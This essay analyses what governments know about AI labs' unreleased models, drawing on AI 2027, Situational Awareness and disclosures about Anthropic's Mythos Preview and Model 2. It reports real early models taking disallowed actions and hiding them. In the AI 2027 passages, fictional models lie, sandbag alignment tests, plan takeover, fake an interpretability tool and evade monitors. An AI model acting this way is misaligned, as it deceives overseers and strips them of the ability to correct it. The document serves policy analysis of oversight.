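# How AI takeoff scenarios portray what governments know about progress inside AI labs

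## What would a government need to know about a lab's unreleased models?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months, and a slow one takes many years. Several writers have published detailed takeoff scenarios since 2024, most of them set in the United States. Typically a single company pulls ahead of its rivals, and the federal government must decide whether to leave it alone, protect it, restrain it or take it over. That decision depends on what officials know, and the company holds most of the facts they would need.

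Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models of their time. They normally use a new model for their own work before selling it, and some models they never sell. Kwon and Casper (2026) call this internal deployment in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They define it as making a system available only within the developer's own organization, where it already does useful work. The work that matters most for takeoff is AI research. While a new model is doing that research, officials who know only the products on sale are judging AI by an older one.

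The delay between a model's development and its release varies. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes the models behind the major chatbots as spending months inside their companies before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had reached gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition, and it planned to hold that model back for months more. According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic held Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skill, for at least six weeks before releasing it, and then only to selected partners for cyber defense. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", apparently stronger than its best available model, which staff used heavily and which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no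 plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2 was a smaller step up than Mythos had been, so a model can stay hidden for a long time without being very far ahead.

Once an AI product is on the market, outsiders can learn about it from user reports, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. These sources don't exist for a model used only inside the company, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing.

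### Four kinds of knowledge

"The government knew about the model" could mean any of four things. Officials might know:

- that the model exists and that staff are using it;
- what it can do;
- how much it speeds up the lab's own research;
- what the lab has found out about its safety, including any signs of misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of goals other than those its developer intended.

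A government would need to know which models a lab has and what they can do. Labs can retrain and reconnect an internal system continuously, with no version number to mark the change, so an official's knowledge of a model may be weeks out of date. Judging what a model can do depends on which configuration officials see. Staff often use versions without the refusals and filters that customers meet, and may let them write to the company's code or launch training runs. A test of the customer version can therefore understate what the model does inside the lab.

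*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional lab called OpenBrain, measures the third with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a lab's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a lab makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run, but leaves out gains from adding more computing power. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to those gains, so when OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10, its total progress speeds up only about fivefold.

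Mythos Preview shows that a government could have the first two kinds of knowledge about a model and still know little about the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's published assessment of the model, lists government organizations among the outside testers. Testers with access to a model can measure its hacking skill, and outside testing found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But testing the model can't show how fast Anthropic's research was going. To estimate that, the company surveyed its technical staff, who put their own productivity at around four times what it would be without AI. Because promising ideas also need scarce computing power to try out at scale, the company estimated that AI had sped up its overall progress by a factor of less than 2.

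The safety findings, too, came partly from Anthropic's own records. Early internal versions of the model had on rare occasions taken clearly disallowed actions and, even more rarely, had seemed to cover them up. Outside testers might catch such behavior if they provoked it, but rare misconduct is easiest to find in a large volume of real use, and most of Anthropic's published test results concern the final version.

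Even an official who had the company's staff survey would still have to judge how much the reported productivity gain speeds up overall progress, which is disputed. Anthropic estimated that it would need a gain roughly ten times larger to double its overall pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects that conversion, arguing that if the gain means people get through their work 40 times faster, progress should much more than double.

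The most thorough outside attempt to measure the speed-up came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. They reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of that acceleration to AI. This compares the lab with its own past, so it is not quite a progress multiplier. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models.

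Readers outside the company got less than that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Anthropic had also written a public and a private version of its August risk report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version put the research speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The two statements are compatible, but an official who had read only the public version would have been more confident than the company was that the speed-up was below 2.

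### Who might know, and how they find out

"The government" also covers several groups with different powers and access to information. The President and close advisers can order almost anything but work from summaries. Security agencies, such as the Defense Department and the intelligence services, have their own reasons to care about hacking and about theft by foreign spies. Technical evaluators can run tests and read the results critically, but they have little power to act on them. The main US evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Congress can legislate and hold hearings. State governments can require reports under their own laws. Allied governments depend on what the lab or the US government tells them.

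These groups can know very different things at the same time. In *AI 2027*, only a few dozen US officials learn what OpenBrain's newest model can do, and Britain learns nothing because its agreement with the lab covers only external deployment. Real legislators have had trouble getting answers even about events already in the news. After Anthropic disclosed security incidents involving its models in the summer of 2026, Representative Greg Casar led a letter demanding information on August 10, and the company replied on August 24. A follow-up letter from Casar's office lists questions still open, including whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents it had reported were the only ones.

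Information reaches officials by several routes, or channels:

- **Voluntary briefing.** The lab tells officials what it wants them to know, and picks the date and the audience.
- **Contract.** An agency that buys a lab's services writes reporting or security terms into the deal.
- **Legal report.** A statute obliges the lab to file or publish certain information on a schedule or after certain events.
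- **Government test.** The lab hands over a model and government evaluators measure it themselves.
- **Outside assessment.** A private evaluator studies the lab on agreed terms and passes on what those terms allow.
- **Inquiry.** Legislators or agencies send the lab questions, often after something has gone wrong.
- **Leak.** Someone gives information to officials or the press without the lab's permission.
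- **Public release.** The lab puts the model on sale and officials find out along with everyone else.

Each channel limits what outsiders can learn, and the limits of outside assessment are the ones an insider has described best. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out before they answer. This access was generous, but the METR staff member who ran the project recalls on the blog Planned Obsolescence having to write every question in advance and tie each one visibly to misalignment risk. That ruled out open-ended requests, such as asking for a detailed description of how the company trains its models. Lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers. A friend of the writer's compared the exercise to checking a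 building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. A government agency that relied on the labs' goodwill could expect similar treatment.

### Measuring the delay

Awareness delay is the time between a capability or safety finding existing inside a lab and a named group of officials learning of it. Three dates are enough for a rough measure:

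1. the day staff first use the model internally;
2. the day the officials in question are told;
3. the day the public learns.

The officials' delay is the time from the first date to the second, and the public's delay is the time from the first to the third. The officials' head start over the public is the time from the second date to the third. It is negative if a leak reaches the press before anyone briefs the government.

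For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives the first and last dates. The first early version went into internal use on February 24, 2026, and the system card is dated April 7, so the public's delay was 42 days. The card doesn't give the date when government testers got the model. They had it before publication, so their delay was under six weeks, but this doesn't show when the White House or Congress learned of it. For Model 2, the Axios account gives only the last of the three dates, which isn't enough to calculate a delay.

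The first date, when internal use began, approximates when the lab learned what it had, and was chosen because labs sometimes publish it. Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and for the first time held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a model widely. Counting from internal use therefore starts a little late. If a safety problem is found only after weeks of use, counting from that date starts too early, and it is better to count from the day of the discovery.

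Each of the four kinds of knowledge also has its own delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that the models it had on July 15, 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published this on November 5, 113 days later. Anyone relying on the public record learned in August that Model 2 existed, but had to wait until November for an outside opinion on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold.

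### What sort of evidence a scenario is

The published scenarios serve different purposes, which affects how to read their accounts of what officials know. *AI 2027* is a forecast whose stated goal is predictive accuracy. It draws on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies. It allows that events in its central year could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is an argument about where AI is heading and what the United States should do. *Plan A*, a later work by the *AI 2027* team, is a recommendation. As Planned Obsolescence summarizes it, the United States and China would agree to let each other, and nearly everyone else, see almost all AI research. Other scenarios are warnings or planning exercises.

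When a scenario includes an official who hasn't been told about a lab's unreleased models, the meaning of that detail depends on whether the scenario is a forecast, a warning or a planning exercise. In a forecast, it is a prediction that can turn out wrong. In a warning, it may be what the writer hopes to prevent. In a planning exercise, the organizers may simply have needed the players to start without that knowledge.

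Stories have an advantage over general statements about transparency because an author has to decide who is told what. The British agreement in *AI 2027* turns a vague worry about allies into a specific claim about how a contract defines one word, and a reader can check how real agreements and laws define it. *AI 2027* is not itself evidence of how they do, because it invents both the wording of the agreement and what follows from it. The tabletop exercises have a similar limit. They show what invited players did with the facts the organizers gave them, which is some evidence about how officials might react but very little about what a lab would tell them.

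## What do officials learn in AI 2027, and when?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to its *About Us* page, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI and called for more openness at the top AI companies when he left. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American lab, as it develops models named Agent-0 to Agent-5. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese lab, is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind by the autumn of 2027. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and one in which it slows down.

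When they published *AI 2027*, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the arrival of an AI able to replace a lab's human researchers. They pushed their median dates back during 2025 but have since brought them forward, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, again expect such an AI in 2027.

The AI Futures Project starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027 because it considers that the last stage of the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". OpenBrain's most important briefing of the government happens two months before that point, and the newspaper leak that informs everyone else happens six months after it.

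### An assurance and a contract

In the story, officials first hear about an unreleased model in late 2025, when OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1. The model is good at hacking and could give terrorists substantial help with a biological weapon. OpenBrain reassures the government that it has aligned the model to refuse malicious requests. AI 2027 doesn't say which officials hear this, or whether anyone in government tests the model.

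OpenBrain tells officials its conclusion about Agent-1 but apparently not its doubts. Its alignment team can't tell whether Agent-1 is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest where someone can check. The model often flatters researchers, and in a few staged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed at a task. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026, so officials learn about it at most a few months before the public does.

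By then Agent-1 has sped up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%, and nobody in the story tells the government. A footnote says that safety researchers had warned for years that a lab might use AI internally to speed up AI research, leaving people unable to keep up. OpenBrain cites this danger as a reason to keep the public uninformed. From then on, the public's picture of the best AI gets steadily more out of date.

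In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department starts buying cyber, data analysis and research services from OpenBrain in late 2026. In the current web version, the department scales up such work instead of starting it. The scenario places the contract under Other Transaction Authority, which frees an agency from many of the usual purchasing rules, but the authors aren't confident about that detail. The contract is public, though OpenBrain doesn't draw attention to it.

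Slow procurement initially limits what the Defense Department gets from its contract with OpenBrain. The contract matters more in 2027, when the government repeatedly amends it to gain control over the company. The government adds security requirements in February, makes staff obtain clearances in the spring, and creates a joint committee in October. AI 2027 includes no disclosure law, so what officials know about OpenBrain's models depends on what the company volunteers and what they can write into the contract.

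### Agent-2 and the silo

In January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that can triple the company's pace of algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that if the model escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself and avoid detection, but they don't know whether it would try. OpenBrain says it isn't releasing Agent-2 because of this danger, though it also wants to focus on using the model for its own research.

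Only a small group, the silo, knows everything Agent-2 can do. It has 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials:

| Company staff | Number | Government officials | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researchers | 140 | White House | 15 |
| Security, monitoring and control | 25 | Defense Department | 10 |
| Teams that assess dangerous capabilities | 15 | Energy Department | 10 |
| Executives | 10 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 10 |
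| Alignment researchers | 10 | US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | 5 |

Only five of the 50 officials in the silo come from the body whose job is to test AI models, and none come from Congress or the State Department. On the company side, the silo includes just ten people who work on alignment. Most of OpenBrain's employees are outside it, since the company already had about 3,000 people a year earlier. The silo also includes Chinese spies, who infiltrated OpenBrain years before.

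In February 2027, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute, mainly to stay on good terms with the executive branch. The officials care most about its hacking ability. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. The Defense Department sees this as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities.

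Officials know by February that Agent-2 exists and that it is very good at hacking. AI 2027 doesn't say whether the presentation to officials covers the safety team's finding about escape, or how much the model speeds up OpenBrain's research. A staff member writes the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalizing the company. The President defers to advisers from the tech industry, who argue against nationalization, and settles for new security requirements in OpenBrain's contract.

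Congress gets no such presentation. AI 2027 says in a footnote that OpenBrain has little to fear from Congress or the courts because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and "too out of the loop". The last reason is partly circular, since being uninformed is one reason Congress can't stop OpenBrain, and that inability lets OpenBrain leave it uninformed.

China then steals Agent-2. An AI agent that monitors network traffic notices an unusual transfer and alerts OpenBrain's leaders, who tell the White House. AI 2027 does not say how soon they call, but the alert and the call both happen in February. The active part of the theft takes less than two hours, so even a prompt call would probably have come too late to stop it. AI 2027 mentions no warning from US intelligence agencies.

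Afterward the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. They are the first government personnel inside the company in the story, and they might have become an important source of information for officials. However, their first priority is to prevent more thefts, and AI 2027 never shows them reporting on the models' capabilities or safety.

### Agent-3, from the briefing to the alarm

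AI 2027's chapters for March and April 2027 describe no contact between OpenBrain and the government. In March, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which writes code better than the best human programmers and quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress. In April, the safety team tries to align it. Agent-3 tells white lies to flatter users and covers up evidence of failure, and before its honesty training it sometimes invents data. It does these things less often as training goes on, but the team can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

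By May, the President and close advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing. They agree that human-level AI is probably imminent but disagree about what it means. The news spreads slowly outside this circle. Most government employees, like most academics and journalists, still underestimate the pace of progress, partly because few people have access to the newest models and partly because it sounds like science fiction.

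The Defense Department contract now requires everyone working on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. As a result, some employees are sidelined or fired, including people sympathetic to AI safety, who are feared as potential whistleblowers. AI 2027 doesn't say whether the company or the government makes these decisions. The clearance requirement is meant to keep secrets from China, but it also removes insiders who might have told officials about misalignment.

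In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved human-level AI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. Outside evaluators get the model a week earlier. One of them retrains it on biological weapons data and finds that it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions. The government concludes that terrorists who obtained the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. OpenBrain releases it anyway, since users can't easily get around the safeguards while the model runs on the company's servers. This is the only outside test AI 2027 describes before the leak, and it covers a product rather than the stronger model OpenBrain uses for its research.

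The White House does not grasp how fast AI is progressing until August, when OpenBrain's progress multiplier is about 25. When the multiplier was two or three, officials could dismiss AI as the equivalent of hiring good assistants. The White House had known about Agent-2 for six months before it became seriously alarmed, and earlier briefings alone might not have removed that delay.

The President also starts to wonder whether the AIs are on America's side, and asks how alignment works. OpenBrain replies that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient. According to an appendix, however, OpenBrain's researchers tried in the spring to verify that Agent-3 was aligned, and the result was inconclusive. Its behavior was consistent with a model that had adopted the intended principles, but also with one that was biding its time. Most people in the silo believed the first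 explanation, so OpenBrain may well be sincere, but its reply doesn't tell the President that the result was inconclusive.

By this time Agent-3 itself may be shaping what officials hear. In another appendix, OpenBrain relies on it more and more over the summer for strategic advice, including on how to manage relations with the government. AI 2027 doesn't give an example of that advice.

### Why British officials stay uninformed

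In AI 2027, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with the British AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only external release as deployment. It uses Agent-2 and Agent-3 every day for its own research without releasing either one, so the agreement doesn't require it to share them. OpenBrain can therefore keep its promise while British officials learn nothing about its best models. The agreement becomes less useful the longer OpenBrain keeps those models in-house, though that is when Britain would most need the information.

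European Union officials are also behind, because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there.

Agent-3-mini is an external release, so the British agreement ought to cover it, but AI 2027 doesn't say whether the British institute is among the evaluators who receive the model a week early. In August the White House finally gives its Five Eyes intelligence allies (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) useful information and limited access to some isolated copies of Agent-3. It wants their goodwill in case of a conflict.

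Washington thus gives British officials their first look at Agent-3 about five months after OpenBrain built it. The model is soon out of date, and in October America's allies are outraged to discover that they had been shown glimpses of obsolete models.

### Agent-4 and the leaked memo

Agent-4 appears in September 2027. A single copy is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies together make algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. It is also misaligned, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

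The evidence against Agent-4 comes from inside OpenBrain. Agent-3, which is helping to supervise the newer model, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. This suggests that Agent-4 has been trying to do those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The human alignment researchers write an internal memo arguing that there is reason for concern and ask to stop using Agent-4 until they know more. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind.

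A government test might not have caught any of this. OpenBrain's own tests of Agent-4 are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so the model recognizes them and behaves well. Outside evaluators using similar tests would probably have concluded that it was aligned. AI 2027 calls it very plausible that nobody would catch such scheming, in which case there would be no memo to leak.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The public first learns of Agent-4 from the resulting article, which reports the warning signs along with evaluations of the model's abilities in bioweapons, persuasion and office work. The executive branch had been receiving briefings since at least February, but Congress has to subpoena administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team to get answers.

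AI 2027 doesn't specify when the White House first hears of Agent-4. Officials have several ways to learn of it before October, including the 50 people in the silo, the personnel on OpenBrain's security team, and the wiretaps the government placed on employees in August to catch spies. Yet no scene shows anyone telling the President about the model, and no official in the silo reacts to the memo before the newspaper prints it. Either none of them saw the memo, or those who did kept quiet or failed to get attention. Beijing, by contrast, has an early warning, because China's last spy passed on plans for Agent-4 before the wiretaps exposed him.

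### How long the news takes

AI 2027 dates events only by month, so any delay calculated from it could be off by several weeks. The table shows when each piece of information is known inside OpenBrain and when others learn it.

| Knowledge | Inside OpenBrain | US executive branch | Congress and the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2's abilities | January 2027 | February, in a presentation | Not stated |
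| Agent-3's abilities | March | By May, in a briefing | July, through a weaker version |
| Agent-3's dishonesty | April | Not stated | Not stated |
| Agent-4's abilities | By September | Not stated | October, through the leak |
| Signs of misalignment in Agent-4 | September | October at the latest | October, through the leak |

The executive branch learns about Agent-2 within about a month and about Agent-3 within about two months. Both delays could be shorter, because the silo already includes officials in January and the President could have been briefed on Agent-3 at any time between March and May. The public waits about four months for Agent-3-mini and never gets the full model. In July, rival companies release models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, so the public gets a rough idea of Agent-2 six months late.

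In AI 2027, OpenBrain chooses to tell the executive branch about new capabilities early, but Congress and the public learn about evidence of misalignment from a newspaper, after an employee breaks the rules and leaks a memo. Both delays last about a month, the first between Agent-2's arrival and its presentation and the second between the memo and the leak. Without the whistleblower, though, Congress and the public might never have learned about the memo, because OpenBrain's leaders had not chosen to release it. The second delay also matters more, since by September OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

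In April, the safety team in AI 2027 sees signs of dishonesty in Agent-3. Four months later, the President asks directly about alignment and hears only that everything is fine.

### What the Oversight Committee knows

After the leak, the White House worries about misalignment, job losses and how powerful OpenBrain has become. It expands the Defense contract again to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. This is the first time the story shows officials hearing directly from the alignment researchers.

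The researchers want OpenBrain to stop all internal use of Agent-4. An appendix gives their reasons: experiments with deliberately misaligned models have shown that current methods can't reliably detect or remove scheming, and both the probes and the adversarial tests are raising alarms about Agent-4. Less worried colleagues and executives answer that these methods often raise false alarms, that even a misaligned Agent-4 can do little harm on secure servers with Agent-3 monitoring it, and that America could lose its lead over China if OpenBrain pauses. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let the work continue at almost full speed.

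The officials have no independent evidence to settle this. Every witness works for OpenBrain, and AI 2027 mentions no government test of Agent-4. The vote is 6–4 for continuing in one ending and 6–4 for slowing down in the other, so two of the ten members switching sides would change the outcome. AI 2027 doesn't say how the government's members vote in either ending.

In the race ending, the committee lets OpenBrain keep using Agent-4. The company retrains it a little, which removes the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals, and from November the committee's evidence comes largely from Agent-5. Agent-5 can predict what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives correct answers in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts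 are harmless. Older models still monitor everything, but Agent-2 does most of this work and is far too weak for it.

The committee's members are impressed by what they see and give Agent-5 more autonomy. They decided months earlier that things were probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. By December, Cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most people with access do so for hours every day. Legislators finally have access to OpenBrain's best model, but it is deceiving them, and the government knows almost nothing true about its aims. Within a few months, Agent-5 will know about everything important that happens in the US government. In this ending, humans are extinct by the end of 2030.

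In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead the committee to vote to slow down. The leak contributes to this decision by prompting both the committee's creation and the public pressure. The members still lack proof against Agent-4 when they vote. OpenBrain then cuts off the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies coordinate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, increasing its expertise about fivefold. It gets enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down only after researchers question isolated copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies.

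In both endings, the committee members must decide before they have good evidence, and their decision determines what evidence they get next. If they had insisted on proof before slowing down, the result would have been the race ending, where Agent-5 prevents that proof from emerging.

Officials become much better informed after the slowdown. OpenBrain builds Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in readable English, so the alignment team can see when it is plotting. The enlarged committee has five to ten government officials, including the President, and five to ten technology executives. Each member can read the records of all interactions with the models except those of consumers. This rule, adopted in November 2027, is meant to stop members from secretly using AI against one another, and it also lets officials see directly how the company uses its models.

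That advantage fades as the models improve. By April 2028 human researchers can't keep up with Safer-4, and AIs have written most of the tests and arguments used to show that it is safe. Officials are again relying on AIs to tell them about AI. They are in a better position than in the race ending because researchers could read the reasoning of the earlier models that helped build and check the later ones. This ending turns out well for most people, but AI 2027 calls its technical assumptions optimistic and recommends neither ending.

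Congress is left out even here. The President announces superhuman AI to the public in May 2028, about a month after Safer-4 appears. During the later election campaign, the Vice President mentions the Oversight Committee without giving details. When his opponent says Congress should control the AI, he replies that Congress would be too slow. In an appendix on who ends up ruling the future, the authors suggest that Congress might discover a plot against democracy by some committee members if other members blew the whistle to Congress or the press.

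## What does Situational Awareness expect the government to notice?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expects the US government to recognize the significance of AI mostly through developments that the public can also see. Officials in *AI 2027*, by contrast, learn about OpenBrain's models mainly from the company's briefings. Aschenbrenner published the series in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. It argues for a forecast instead of narrating events month by month, so it has no scene in which someone tells the President about a new model. He based it on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

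Aschenbrenner extrapolates trends in computing power and algorithms, and concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "strikingly plausible" by 2027. By AGI he means AI that can fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Millions of copies of such an AI could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in about a year. He calls this an intelligence explosion, and expects it to produce superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, by 2030. In 2024 he thought perhaps a few hundred people understood this, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs.

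### How Washington wakes up

*The Project*, the Situational Awareness chapter on the government's response, predicts that evidence will accumulate until officials can't dismiss it. By about 2025/26, models outdo people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027/28, AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office jobs widely. The first terrifying demonstrations also happen along the way, such as a model helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems on its own. Leading scientists, executives and officials gradually agree that AGI is close. Aschenbrenner also expects someone to discover that China has infiltrated the leading American labs, and thinks this is fairly likely to be a major part of what finally triggers the government's response.

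AI companies' revenue and share prices are another signal. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reportedly doubled in six months, to $2 billion in February 2024. Aschenbrenner extends that trend and projects that a big tech company will earn $100 billion a year from AI around mid-2026, and that the first $10 trillion company will follow soon afterward. He expects soaring share prices to persuade people who ignored AI to take it seriously, much as the stock market's collapse in 2020 persuaded many people to take Covid seriously.

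Situational Awareness expects the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026/27, as people in the Pentagon and Congress ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. It expects some form of government project to be under way by 2027/28. The government might work with AI labs much as the Defense Department works with Boeing, without nationalizing them.

Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted", but on his dates it notices at an earlier stage of AI progress than the government in *AI 2027*. In his more gradual timeline, AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27, at least 3 times in 2027/28 and at least 10 times in 2028/29. Washington therefore becomes alarmed while the speed-up is still about twofold at most. The White House in *AI 2027* doesn't grasp the pace until OpenBrain's progress multiplier is about 25.

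He isn't confident in that order of events, though. In the chapter on aligning superintelligence, he writes that by default people will probably be well into the intelligence explosion before they realize it has begun. In *The Project*, he leaves open whether the government catches on in the middle of it or a couple of years earlier.

### What officials know about models inside the labs

*Situational Awareness* describes no regular government briefings and no required reports. Aschenbrenner mentions congressional briefings once, as a place where people ask about a Manhattan Project, but he doesn't say who gives them or what they cover. He doubts that regulation could keep up with an intelligence explosion, and wants a government chain of command instead. Officials running a government project would presumably learn about its models by managing it. Until then, government awareness in his account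 mostly means that officials become convinced AI will keep improving and will decide the military balance, which they could conclude without knowing about any unreleased models.

Situational Awareness' chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, says more about who knows the labs' secrets but hardly mentions officials. Thousands of employees have access to the most important secrets, with almost no vetting, and some talk about them at parties. The leading labs have also stopped publishing their advances, so Aschenbrenner jokes that they share their discoveries with Chinese researchers but not with American ones.

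The only direct remark in Situational Awareness about what a senior official knows is that the national security adviser would have a breakdown if he understood how weak the labs' security was. The remark is about security rather than what the models can do, and some of the facts were already public, so an adviser who didn't know them had overlooked published information. For example, Google DeepMind had published a scale of security levels from 0 to 4, and Aschenbrenner writes that it admitted to being at 0.

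Aschenbrenner wants security clearances, constant monitoring, intrusion tests by the National Security Agency, and a limit of perhaps a few dozen people who know the details of each breakthrough. The tests would put government staff in contact with the labs, but their job would be to prevent theft, like that of the security personnel in *AI 2027*. Tighter secrecy would also mean fewer employees could tip off officials, and he doesn't propose including any officials in the group who know the details.

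The chapter on the intelligence explosion does not discuss what officials would know while it was happening, but two of its footnotes are relevant. One says that AI research may be easier to automate than biology, in which case the explosion could start before any frightening demonstration of what AI can do in biology. The other suggests that a lab might do only one or two big training runs during the explosion, with many improvements saved up for each. Models would then improve in large jumps, so officials who judged progress by finished models would get little warning.

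A US government that relies on public signals, such as a stock market boom, also gives up the head start that a confidential briefing could provide. Aschenbrenner expects the same leaps in AI ability and trillion-dollar investments to alert Beijing as well as Washington.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) tries to specify what he leaves out. It proposes reports at regular intervals, whenever computing power passes set thresholds, and whenever staff detect worrying capabilities. It also proposes protected channels for dissent and whistleblowing. These rules would apply inside a centralized project, so they wouldn't help officials who were still deciding whether to start one.

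### Did officials lack information about Covid?

Aschenbrenner compares the coming years to February and March 2020. He recalls despairing because Covid infections were plainly growing exponentially while almost nobody took them seriously. The mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10% of GDP.

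In this account, officials had enough information but failed to act on it. Aschenbrenner held no public office, yet he saw enough to buy masks and bet against the stock market. But his evidence consists only of his own memories and a mayor's public statements, which don't establish what federal health officials knew at the time.

The comparison with an epidemic fits AI products that anyone can try better than it fits internal models. An epidemic eventually fills hospitals whether or not officials have been paying attention, but a lab can use a model for months without outsiders seeing any effect. A delay in noticing would also matter more with AI. If AI were compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, labs would make ten months' worth of progress at the old rate in one month of official disbelief.

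### Why the atomic bomb took 28 months

Aschenbrenner's main historical precedent is the atomic bomb. In his version, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, incompetent officials did little, and the United States ignored a British report for months before launching a full effort in December 1941. Readers can check these dates against Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, published in August 1945, and the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)* and *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

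| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 1939 | Columbia University physicists tell the Navy about fission, and the Navy asks them to keep it informed |
| August 1939 | Einstein writes to Roosevelt |
| October 11, 1939 | Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, presents the letter to him |
| October 21, 1939 | A government committee on uranium holds its first meeting |
| February 1940 | The Army and Navy provide $6,000 for materials |
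| Summer 1941 | Roosevelt's science chief, Vannevar Bush, sees a draft of the British report |
| October 9, 1941 | Bush briefs Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace |
| December 6, 1941 | Bush's deputy, James Conant, announces an "all out" effort |

Aschenbrenner is right that the delay was long and early support was meager. The full effort began 28 months after Einstein's letter. By November 1941 the government had approved only about $300,000 for uranium projects, while a single MIT laboratory had a budget of several million.

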